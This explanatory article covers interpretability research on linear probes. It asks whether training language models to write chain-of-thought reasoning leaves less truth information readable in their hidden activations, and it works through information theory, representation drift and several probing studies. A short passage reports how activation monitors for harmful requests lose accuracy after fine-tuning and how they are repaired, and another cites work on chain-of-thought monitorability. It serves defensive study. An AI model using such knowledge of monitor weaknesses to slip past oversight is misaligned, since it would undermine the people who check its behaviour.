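# Why training a model to write out its reasoning can remove truth information from its hidden activations

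## Hidden states, probes and written reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads a prompt, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats. Around 2022, researchers found that models do much better at mathematics and logic when they write intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are called a chain of thought, and developers now routinely train models to write them. Other researchers study a model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network, instead of its output. Their most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the right answer to the question, from the activations alone.

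Further training can improve a model's written answers much more than it improves what a probe can read from its hidden states. This is puzzling, because a model that gets better at a task would be expected to carry more of the answer inside it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, compared seven models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B family. Some had only general pretraining, and others had further training, in three cases to write long reasoning. On the hardest true-or-false version of a logic-grid task, the best of the other models beat the base model by 30 percentage points in its written answers. The gain for a probe that read the models before they had written anything was at most 2 points. On a true-or-false set of mathematics problems, the two gains were 49 points and 11 points.

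*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports a starker gap within a single model, using synthetic puzzles. When prompted to write a rationale first, Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles, compared with the 18% expected from guessing. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the model's eventual answer 17.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The same kind of probe predicted it 85.7% of the time when applied one token before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion.

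Neither result shows that training removed anything. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe's score rose too little, but it did not fall. Han and colleagues studied one finished model without comparing it to a model trained differently. The stronger claim is that training a model to write out its reasoning can leave less of the answer readable in its early activations than training it to answer immediately. The direct evidence for this claim is limited and mixed, and how much weight each result deserves depends on where the probe reads, what label it predicts and which model's activations it reads.

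### Hidden states

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at one token position and one layer is a hidden state, usually written *h*. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state. A 60-token puzzle therefore produces 720 hidden states in the small model, and a typical probe reads one of them.

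Which one matters a great deal, because information in these models flows in one direction. The hidden state at a given position can draw on the tokens up to and including that position and on nothing after it. Zhang and colleagues write this compactly. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ … *y*ₜ are the tokens the model has written so far, the hidden state they read is

c*ₜ* = f(*x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ),

and the model draws its next token from a distribution that depends on c*ₜ*. Before the model writes anything, *t* is zero and only *x* remains. So the hidden state at the last prompt token is already complete when the first word of reasoning appears, and no amount of good reasoning afterwards can change it. Whatever a probe reads there, the network worked out in a single pass through its layers.

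The pre-answer token is the one just before the final answer. If the model has written a page of reasoning, the hidden state there can draw on the whole page, which may already contain the answer in plain words. In a model that answers at once, this token comes almost immediately after the question, with perhaps a few words of fixed formatting in between. Comparing "the hidden state before the answer" across the two kinds of model therefore means comparing a state that can draw on the model's own worked solution with one that can draw only on the question.

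Researchers also differ in which layer they read. Zhang and colleagues read the last layer, whose output is used to predict the next token. Others read a middle layer, or fit a separate probe at every layer and report all the scores. Two published scores may differ only because they come from different layers.

### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe computes

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

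Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, which is the probability it assigns to "true". The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a state lies along it, the higher this probability.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the language model over examples with known labels and stores the hidden states. An optimiser then adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For an example with label *y* (1 for true, 0 for false), this loss is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The language model stays frozen. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that probes are kept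 simple so that they read what the hidden state encodes instead of learning the task themselves. A large enough classifier might solve the puzzle from a hidden state that contains only the question, so its success would reveal little about the language model.

An even simpler method, which needs no optimiser, sets *w* to the average hidden state of the true examples minus the average of the false ones. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) builds its probes this way at the last token before the reasoning starts, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:". It scores new examples by how closely their hidden states align with the direction of *w*.

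A probe should be judged by its held-out accuracy, the share of examples outside its training set that it labels correctly. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable parameters, so with 400 training examples it can usually fit any labels, even random ones. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains on 80% of its examples and tests on the remaining 20%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* divides its questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four. It divides by question because hidden states from the same chain of thought closely resemble one another, and a probe trained on half of a chain could use that resemblance to label the other half.

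Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. In the same work, only 17% of the hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B carried the positive label, so a probe that always predicted the negative label would be 83% accurate but useless. The usual remedy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three positive examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The probe orders eight of the nine possible pairs correctly (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe has found a signal but tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones.

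Decodability is how well a newly trained probe of a stated kind predicts the label on held-out examples. The kind of probe matters because a linear probe can miss information that is present in some other form.

### Oliver, Ethan and four meanings of "truth"

A logic puzzle helps illustrate what a probe might detect. On an island, every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A visitor meets two inhabitants, Oliver and Ethan. Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight or Ethan is a knave." Ethan says, "Oliver is a knight." The task is to work out whether each of them is a knight or a knave.

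If Oliver were a knave, his statement would be false, so both halves of it would be false. Ethan would then be a knight, because the second half is false only if he is one. But Ethan says that Oliver is a knight, which would be false, and a knight cannot say something false. So Oliver is a knight. Ethan's statement is therefore true, and he is a knight too.

The example comes from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, who built a generator for such Knights and Knaves puzzles with two to eight inhabitants. In general each person *i* is a knight exactly when their statement is true. Writing O for "Oliver is a knight" and E for "Ethan is a knight", the puzzle asks for values that satisfy

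(O ⇔ (O or not E)) and (E ⇔ O).

Only one of the four possible combinations solves the puzzle, and the generator keeps only puzzles with a single solution. This makes the puzzles convenient for probing, because every conclusion about a character has a definite truth value that depends on the whole puzzle.

A researcher who reports that a probe finds "the truth" could mean at least four things. The oldest meaning is whether a standalone statement, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada," is true. Researchers had trained probes for this before 2023, but critics showed that some of them failed on statements containing "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) then used simple, unambiguous statements and found directions in Meta's LLaMA-2 models that separated true from false. The separation was more general across topics in larger models. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings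 in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later used a one-layer toy model to show how such a direction can arise. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so telling them from false ones helps the model predict the text that follows.

"Ethan is a knight" is true or false only given the puzzle, so the relevant label is the correct answer to the task. Xie and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no label by appending a conclusion to the puzzle text. For example, the puzzle followed by "Ethan is a knight" is labeled true, and the same puzzle followed by "Ethan is a knave" is labeled false. The truth information that goes missing from a model trained to reason in text is information about this label.

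A model's hidden state can carry the correct answer even when the model outputs a wrong one. Mallen and Belrose (2023) showed this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to judge additions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic error when it named Bob, who believes that the first digit of every sum should be one higher. Given "3 + 29 = 42" with Bob's name, such a model should output "True". The researchers then trained probes only on Alice's easy sums, where the correct answer and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to track either. When tested on Bob's hard sums, where the two can differ, the difference-in-means probe still tracked the correct answer, with an average AUROC of 0.81.

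A third kind of label is an intermediate value that the model might need to reach the answer. In the island puzzle, it could be what follows about Ethan if Oliver is a knave. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* labels each step of a bracket-matching task with the number of brackets still open, and each step of a word problem with the arithmetic operation it performs. A model could hold such values without yet having the answer, or reach the answer without ever producing them.

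Finally, a probe can predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which is different from predicting the correct answer. Suppose a model wrongly concludes that Ethan is a knave. The label for "Ethan is a knight" is still "true", because the puzzle settles it, but the label for the model's own correctness is "false". A probe for correctness might reach a respectable AUROC just by detecting that a puzzle is long and tangled, since the model tends to fail on such puzzles, without detecting who is a knight.

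*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* predicts the answer the model will eventually give, which is closely related to these labels but not identical. Han and colleagues keep only the runs in which the model was right, so the eventual answer and the correct answer are the same.

### Terse and verbose training

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a narrower set of examples. For the island puzzles Xie and colleagues did it in two formats. In answer-only fine-tuning the model sees the question followed by the answer. In chain-of-thought fine-tuning it sees the question, a series of reasoning steps and then the answer. Both formats begin with the same puzzle text, and in neither does the training loss cover that text. The loss measures how well the model predicts what comes afterwards, and only that part differs. A terse training example for Oliver and Ethan asks the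 model to produce this:

> Oliver is a knight. Ethan is a knight.

A verbose one asks for something like this:

> Assume Oliver is a knight. His claim holds, because its first half is true. Assume Ethan is a knight. His claim holds too, because Oliver is a knight. Nothing contradicts these assumptions. Oliver is a knight. Ethan is a knight.

Xie and colleagues generated their reasoning steps with a program that goes through the characters one at a time, assumes a role for each, checks the statements and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. On this puzzle its first guesses lead to no contradiction, so the text is short and the program never examines the case where Oliver is a knave. In one of their five-person examples, the program takes thirteen steps and withdraws its first assumption.

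Pengmei and colleagues put the difference between the formats into two formulas. They trained transformers from scratch instead of fine-tuning existing ones, but the objectives have the same form. With *q* for the question, the answer-only model maximises

log *p*(answer | *q*),

and the chain-of-thought model maximises

log *p*(reasoning | *q*) + log *p*(answer | reasoning, *q*).

The answer term in the second formula is conditioned on the reasoning, so the chain-of-thought model learns to predict the answer from the question and the written steps. The answer-only model has to predict it from the question alone.

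The models in each of their pairs differed only in their training text, which makes the comparison very clean. In one task, the models had to sort three entities by some attribute. Both versions were perfect on entities they had practised with, but on entities they had never sorted before, the answer-only model scored 18% and the chain-of-thought model 92%. Written steps do not always help this much. When the task was to find the one entity common to several lists, both versions failed almost completely on new entities, and Xie and colleagues found that Llama3-8B struggled to learn island puzzles from the verbose format.

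A teacher is a model whose outputs or hidden states are used to train another model, the student. A verbose teacher has learned to write its reasoning before it answers, while a terse teacher has learned the same task in the answer-only format. "Comparing the two teachers with probes" can mean two quite different experiments.

One option is to probe the teachers themselves. A researcher fine-tunes two copies of one base model, one in each format, gives both the same unseen puzzles and trains a new probe on each copy's hidden states. The probes have to be new because fine-tuning may change how a model encodes the answer, and a probe trained beforehand could fail even if the answer is still there. If the new probe scores lower on the verbose copy at the last prompt token, verbose training has left less of the answer readable at that point than terse training did.

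In the other experiment, the researcher probes students, which are new models trained on the teachers' written responses to a set of puzzles. One student trains on the verbose teacher's responses and the other on the terse teacher's. The students receive only text from the teachers. A probe may find nothing in the verbose teacher's hidden state at the end of the prompt, but the teacher still writes out every step, and its student can learn from all of them. A low probe score in the teacher therefore does not predict a low score in the student, and a difference between the students does not show what either teacher held internally.

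Existing studies differ in whether their models learned from another model's reasoning. Pengmei and colleagues and Xie and colleagues trained models directly on program-generated text, so their models can stand in for a verbose and a terse teacher, but neither study trained a student. Zhang and colleagues examined three reasoning models. Two are students trained on another model's written reasoning, and the third learned by reinforcement from rewards for its own attempts. Zhang and colleagues measured their reported gains against the pretrained base model, not against a terse twin trained on the same tasks.

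Some methods train a student model on a teacher's hidden states. Xie and colleagues describe 2023 work by Deng and colleagues that represented reasoning steps as vectors and used those vectors as training targets. The teacher's probe score matters directly for these methods, because a student that copies a hidden state cannot get an answer from it that the state does not contain.

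## What it means for truth information to be missing

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model to write out its reasoning on island puzzles, trains a probe at the last prompt token to label conclusions such as "Ethan is a knight" as true or false, and gets an AUROC of 0.52. Several quite different things could produce that score, so it doesn't by itself show that the hidden state lacks the answer.

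When a probe fails to find the answer in a hidden state, the model may not have computed it by that point. The state would then hold only the facts of the puzzle, such as who said what, and the deduction would happen later in the text. The model may also have computed the answer somewhere else, for example at layer 20 when the probe reads layer 12. The answer may be in the state that the probe reads, but in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Training may also have erased an answer that the model used to hold there. If the researcher reused a probe from before the fine-tuning, it may be out of date because the model's encoding has changed, which is known as representation drift.

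Only erasure fits the ordinary meaning of "removed", and even erasure is rarely complete.

### The hidden state still determines the question

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a label *Y* is

H(*Y*) = −Σ p(*y*) log₂ p(*y*),

which is 1 bit for a label that is true half the time. The conditional entropy H(*Y* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the hidden state *h*. The difference between them is the Shannon (or mutual) information that *h* carries about *Y*:

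I(*h*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *h*).

Under this definition, *h* can carry information about *Y* no matter how hard it is to compute *Y* from *h*. In the island puzzle, the puzzle text and the conclusion together determine the truth value. If different prompts always produce different hidden states, then *h* determines the prompt and therefore the label. The conditional entropy of *Y* given *h* is then zero, so *h* carries the full bit whether or not the model has worked anything out.

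Different prompts seem to produce different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove this for the last token of the prompt, under mild conditions. The distance between two prompts' hidden states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. For any two different prompts, the researchers construct weights that produce different hidden states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn initial weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero, and the proof shows that gradient descent does not move them into it.

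They also looked for collisions in real models, counting two prompts as a collision if their last-token states were less than one millionth apart. They found none among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error, but it used the states at every position. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

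*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to a model's next-token probabilities. By Shannon's measure, then, these probabilities also contain the solution to the puzzle.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. They are right about Shannon information, but that measure cannot distinguish a verbose teacher from a terse one, because both retain all of it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already raised this problem for grammar probes. They showed that the hidden states of the language model BERT carry exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and argued that the field needed a formal account of how easy the information is to extract. They also advised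 researchers to use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of Shannon information. This advice would not work for comparing the teachers, because a strong enough probe could solve the puzzles itself.

The argument works only if the prompt determines the label. The model's final answer may not meet this condition. A model that samples its text at random may answer the same puzzle differently on different runs, so its prompt state cannot fully determine its final answer.

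### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) changed the definition of information so that it depends on what the reader can compute. Its motivating example is a set of intercepted coded messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from them.

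Let V be the set of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor *f* takes the hidden state, or no input at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for each possible label. Xu and colleagues define

H_V(*Y* | *h*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*h*](*Y*) that any *f* in V can reach,

H_V(*Y* | ∅) = the same minimum when *f* gets no input,

I_V(*h* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y* | ∅) − H_V(*Y* | *h*).

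The last quantity is the V-information, or usable information. The definition also requires that a predictor can always ignore its input, so usable information is never negative.

When V is the set of linear probes, the quantity inside the average is the cross-entropy loss used to train them, measured in bits. Usable information is then how much lower the loss is for the best linear probe than for the best constant guess. For a label that is true half the time, the best constant guess has a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.4 bits, the hidden state carries 0.6 bits of linearly usable information. If V contains every possible function, the definition becomes Shannon's. Accuracy and AUROC are rougher measures of the same thing, and they also depend on both the hidden state and the kind of reader.

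The two kinds of information behave differently under computation. Shannon information obeys the data processing inequality, which states that for any function *t*,

I(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*).

Processing can lose information about *Y* but cannot add any, though it can increase the amount that is usable. In Xu and colleagues' example, *X* is an encrypted text, *t* is the decryption algorithm and V is a class of programs that process ordinary language. The programs get almost nothing from *X* and a good deal from *t*(*X*), even though the encrypted text already determines everything in the decrypted text. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

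When a transformer is given a puzzle, its early layers already determine the answer, but a linear probe cannot read it until later layers have carried out some of the deduction. A low linear probe score at the last prompt token may therefore mean only that the network has not done that deduction yet.

### Two random bits and their XOR

The smallest example has two random bits, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The label is *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The model stores each bit linearly, along its own direction, so a linear probe on the hidden state can compute any score of the form *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*. Such a probe can recover either bit perfectly.

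| *a* | *b* | *a* XOR *b* | *r*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*) | *r*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | *r*₁ − 2*r*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe cannot recover the XOR of *a* and *b*. A positive weight on *a* raises the scores of the third row, where the label is 1, and the fourth row, where the label is 0, by the same amount. A negative weight lowers both equally, and the same is true of *b*. The four cases are equally common, so the loss is lowest when both weights are zero. The trained probe outputs 0.5 for every case. Its accuracy is 50% and its loss is the full 1 bit, so the linearly usable information is zero.

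AUROC is also 0.5, whatever the weights. The scores of the two positive cases always have the same sum as the scores of the two negative cases, so one pair lies inside the other on the number line. Exactly half of the comparisons between a positive and a negative case are therefore correct. Accuracy is less reliable here. Someone who sets the weights by hand can get three of the four cases right by predicting 1 whenever *a* + *b* is above 0.5, even though the ordering is no better than chance.

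A small nonlinear probe with two intermediate units, *r*₁ and *r*₂ in the table, reaches 100% accuracy because *r*₁ − 2*r*₂ equals the XOR in every row. If the model's next layer computes *r*₁ − 2*r*₂ and stores the result along a third direction, a linear probe on that layer also reaches 100%. The Shannon information is 1 bit in both layers, but the model's computation raises the linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit.

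Island puzzles contain steps of this kind. Ethan's claim that Oliver is a knight fits a proposed pair of roles only when Ethan and Oliver are both knights or both knaves, which is XOR with the labels swapped. A model could store a proposed role for each of them, and a linear probe still could not read whether the roles fit Ethan's claim.

Real models are less clear-cut than the example. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that the XOR of two features is often linearly readable in language models. In the paper's toy model, a linear readout could recover both a feature and its XOR with another feature, but the XOR needed much larger weights. Researchers often penalise large weights when they train a probe, so the probe can miss such a signal even when a linear readout exists. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) likewise treats linear storage and linear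 readability as separate assumptions.

### Collapse and drift in experiments

An old probe can give the same result whether information has been erased or has drifted. Dingeto (2026) produced both erasure and drift in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* and showed how they differ. The paper is mainly about tools that describe a model's hidden states in words. Its test bed is useful here because the researcher knows exactly what each hidden state could contain.

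Dingeto trained small transformers from scratch on 120,000 stories made from a template. The transformers have 8 layers and 256 numbers per hidden state. The template has five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The probes read layer 4 at a fixed sentence that comes after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. The last two slots serve as a control, because the hidden state cannot hold words that come later in the story.

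In one experiment, Dingeto added a training objective that pulled each hidden state towards a lossy reconstruction of itself. If the reconstruction captured the gist of a story but left out the object, the easiest way to make the state resemble it was to stop varying the state with the object. The objective removed readable slot content at every strength tested, and newly trained probes also lost accuracy. Dingeto calls this representation collapse.

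The new probes were linear, so the experiment shows only that the content was no longer linearly readable, and Dingeto's description of it as "gone" is too strong. The paper also gives no before-and-after scores for the collapse. The models still predicted the stories as well as before, perhaps because they could retrieve the lost details from the hidden states of earlier tokens, although Dingeto did not test this.

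Continued training without that objective had a different effect. Old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. Probes also failed completely in all six pairs when Dingeto moved them between models trained from different random starting points. To test whether the content had survived, Dingeto ran the same texts through both models of a pair and fitted an affine map, *h* ↦ *Ah* + *d*, that translates one model's hidden states into the other's. The fit used about 7,000 pairs of states and no labels. With this map, the old probes regained their original performance in all nine cases.

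A short calculation shows why this counts as evidence of drift. Applying the old probe to a translated state *h*′ gives

*w*·(*Ah*′ + *d*) + *b* = (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*h*′ + (*w*·*d* + *b*),

which is just another linear probe on *h*′. If the map rescues the old probe, a linear probe that works on the new states must exist. The map could not have learned the task from labels, because it never saw any. Rotating the space recovered only about half of the lost performance. Nearly full recovery took a map that also stretched or sheared the space, changing it along some 16 to 64 dimensions.

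Larger models drift in a similar way. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to detect content such as harmful requests and personal data from activations at the last prompt token. Duan then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The original probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the LoRA tests. In a sample of 42 tests, newly trained probes regained a median of 98% of the loss.

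Duan also tried maps fitted without labels, and they repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. A case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the detailed scores are convincing. Probes for personal data had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of states made the scores much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

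### Content that fades when training stops rewarding it

A model can also lose readable content without any objective that pushes against it. Dingeto found this while testing a method for keeping content readable, called RECAP. It attaches small linear classifiers, known as auxiliary heads, to a hidden layer and trains them together with the model. The combined loss is

L = L_LM + *λ* L_heads,

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, L_heads measures how badly the heads predict the chosen content, and *λ* sets the balance. The second term rewards the model for storing the content where a linear classifier can find it. Dingeto measured success with separately trained probes, because the heads might have adapted to the model in ways that no other reader could use.

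In the story models, the separate probes read the chosen slots perfectly in all five runs. Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, with heads that predicted which of 64 common content words had appeared in the recent text. New probes on this model reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on a control model trained without heads on the same data in the same order. The heads raised the next-token loss by an estimated 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero over three runs.

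The method initially failed when Dingeto trained the heads to predict which of 512 words appeared in a passage. Most of the words are absent from any given passage, so the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and the new probes found nothing. Giving rare and common outcomes equal weight in the loss fixed this. Even content that probes can read may not affect the model's behaviour. When Dingeto replaced the hidden state that held the chosen content, the behaviour barely changed.

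Dingeto then removed the heads and fine-tuned the Pythia model on ordinary text. The average AUROC of probes on one group of the chosen words fell from 0.983 to 0.827 within 250 steps and to 0.789 after 2,000, close to the control model's 0.770. Dingeto trained new probes at each stage, so drift cannot explain the decline. Words that the heads had never covered stayed about as readable as before. A second run, on new text from the original training source, gave almost the same result, which suggests that removing the heads caused the decline, rather than the change of text. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved most of the readability. Each of these results comes from a single run.

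This is the closest parallel to the verbose teacher, which can work out the answer later in the text and may need it less at the end of the prompt. The parallel is imperfect because none of Dingeto's experiments trained a model on a chain of thought, and the content consisted of words the model had already read and only had to keep, whereas a model has to derive the answer to a puzzle.

Content can fade much more slowly. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted ones. To test whether the models still understood them, the researchers replaced an expansion in the context with an omitted one that had the same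 meaning, and compared the hidden states before and after. The states stayed almost identical at first, and began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more training than the models had needed to stop producing the omitted expansions. A model trained on English and French, then fine-tuned only on English, showed the same sequence.

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of representations to random noise in the weight updates. With the optimiser they used, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate *η*. After *t* steps, a weight moves about *ηt* if the steps have a consistent direction, but only about *η*√*t* if their directions are random. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/*η* when the direction is consistent and 1/*η*² when it is random. The time to suppress the behaviour scaled as 1/*η*, and the time to lose the representations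 scaled as 1/*η*². A penalty for moving away from the original weights could preserve the representations completely.

This differs greatly from Dingeto's 250 steps, possibly because Dingeto's content depended on an added reward that had just ended, while the model had learned the grammar in pretraining. If noise caused a verbose teacher to lose truth information, the amount lost should grow with the length of the fine-tuning and depend strongly on the learning rate. A researcher could check both.

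### Telling the causes apart

Each cause of a low score predicts a different result when the researcher changes the probe, the place where it reads or the model.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: the old probe is out of date | Train a new linear probe at the same layer and position | The new probe succeeds |
| The answer is at another layer or position | Train new linear probes at every layer and at later tokens | Some of them succeed |
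| The answer is in a form that a linear probe cannot read | Train a small nonlinear probe on the same states, and another on a control | It succeeds on the states and fails on the control |
| The model has not computed the answer there | Train probes for the ingredients of the puzzle as well as for the answer | The ingredients are readable, and the answer is not, before or after fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning erased the answer | Train the same kinds of probe before and after fine-tuning | The probes succeed before and fail after |

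The nonlinear test needs a control because the probe may compute the answer itself, as it did in the XOR example. An early layer can serve as the control, because its activations already determine the puzzle but the model has done little to solve it by that point. If the same small probe does equally well there, its success is not evidence that the model deduced the answer. Pimentel and colleagues make a similar comparison by subtracting the score on a simplified version of the representation from the score on the full one.

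Truth information can be missing because training erased it or because the model never computed the answer. The two cases look the same in the finished model, so only an earlier version of the model can distinguish them. For a verbose teacher, that version is the base model before fine-tuning. If new probes fail on the base model and the verbose teacher but succeed on the terse teacher, then terse training added truth information that verbose training did not, and neither removed any.

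## What probes find after training on written reasoning

Four studies have probed language models that learned to produce different amounts of written reasoning. None of them runs the most direct test, which would train new truth-value probes at the last prompt token of a verbose and a terse copy of one model. Xie and colleagues trained both copies but probed only the terse one. Zhang and colleagues probed several models before any reasoning, but none was a terse copy of another. Pengmei and colleagues probed both verbose and terse models, but their paper is inconsistent about which position they probed. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) report clear scores for a terse and a verbose version of the same model, but their probes predict whether the model relied on a hint, not whether an answer is true.

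### Answer-only training on island puzzles

Xie and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained only on answers learns to solve the island puzzles or just memorises them. They fine-tuned seven copies of Llama3-8B in the answer-only format, one for each puzzle size from two to eight inhabitants. For the probes, they used 200 correct and 200 incorrect conclusions, each appended to its puzzle. They fitted a linear probe to the activations from each layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes every position separately.

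The probe's accuracy, averaged over the seven copies, was nearly perfect around the 14th or 15th of the model's 32 layers. In the original Llama3-8B, it usually stayed below 90%. Accuracy passed 85% at later layers for puzzles with more inhabitants, as one would expect if the model works through the puzzle over successive layers.

These accuracies are limited evidence because they were measured on the same 400 statements that the probe trained on. A linear probe can fit almost any labels on so few examples, so one trained to convergence, with no penalty on its weights, should have scored about 100% on the original model too. It didn't, so something must have restricted the fit, such as a weight penalty or a limit on the number of training steps. The scores therefore measure roughly how easily true and false conclusions can be separated. Terse training clearly made this easier, but nobody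 knows how well these probes would label a new puzzle.

Another classifier in the same study gives some idea of how much lower a held-out score can be. Xie and colleagues took training puzzles that the terse model had solved, changed a small part of each, and recorded whether the model could still solve it. A linear classifier on the model's activations predicted this with an AUROC of at most 0.70 for three-person puzzles, tested on the 20% of puzzles held out of its training. Simple features such as word counts and text length gave an AUROC of 0.627. Because the classifier predicts how robust a solution is, its score can't be carried over to truth values.

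The researchers never probed a model fine-tuned on chains of thought. Llama3-8B had struggled to learn the puzzles from written reasoning, so a low probe score might only have meant that it could not solve them. GPT-4o-mini learned much better from written reasoning, and after training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, that version generally beat the one trained only on answers. But OpenAI does not give outside researchers access to the model's activations.

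In the remaining half of the comparison, training on answers alone seems to add truth information that probes can read from the model's hidden activations.

### Before the first written word

Zhang and colleagues probe seven Qwen2.5-7B models after the problem and before any reasoning, which is the right point for this report's question. One is the base model, and another, Math, is the base model with further pretraining on mathematical text. Each of these also has a version trained to follow instructions. The other three are reasoning models. R1Distill and SimpleRL were trained directly from Math, and OpenR1 from Math's instruction-following version. R1Distill and OpenR1 were trained on responses written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while SimpleRL was trained by reinforcement learning.

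The main tasks were logic grids (working out who lives in which house), chains of syllogisms (MuseD) and competition mathematics (MATH). HaluEval, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning, served as a control. The table gives results for the true-or-false versions, in which guessing scores 50%. Each gain is the largest that any of the other six models achieved over the base model.

| Task | Probe on base model | Probe on untrained network | Largest probe gain | Largest gain in written answers |
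|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic grids, hard | 60.3% | 52.2% | 2.1 points | 30.1 points |
| Logic grids, medium | 63.7% | 53.8% | 5.3 points | 25.8 points |
| Logic grids, easy | 80.7% | 51.2% | 3.7 points | 25.3 points |
| Syllogisms, hard | 92.4% | 51.7% | 3.6 points | 20.0 points |
| Mathematics | 64.9% | 53.7% | 10.8 points | 49.1 points |
| Factual questions | 60.0% | 52.3% | 2.4 points | 10.8 points |

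The gain on the hard logic grids may well be noise. With 2,000 test questions and an accuracy near 60%, one standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2000), or about 1.1 points, and the reported gain is the best of six comparisons. The 12-point gain on multiple-choice mathematics is far too large to be noise. Zhang and colleagues summarise the improvement as less than 5% at nearly every training stage, which is fair for the logic tasks but not for mathematics.

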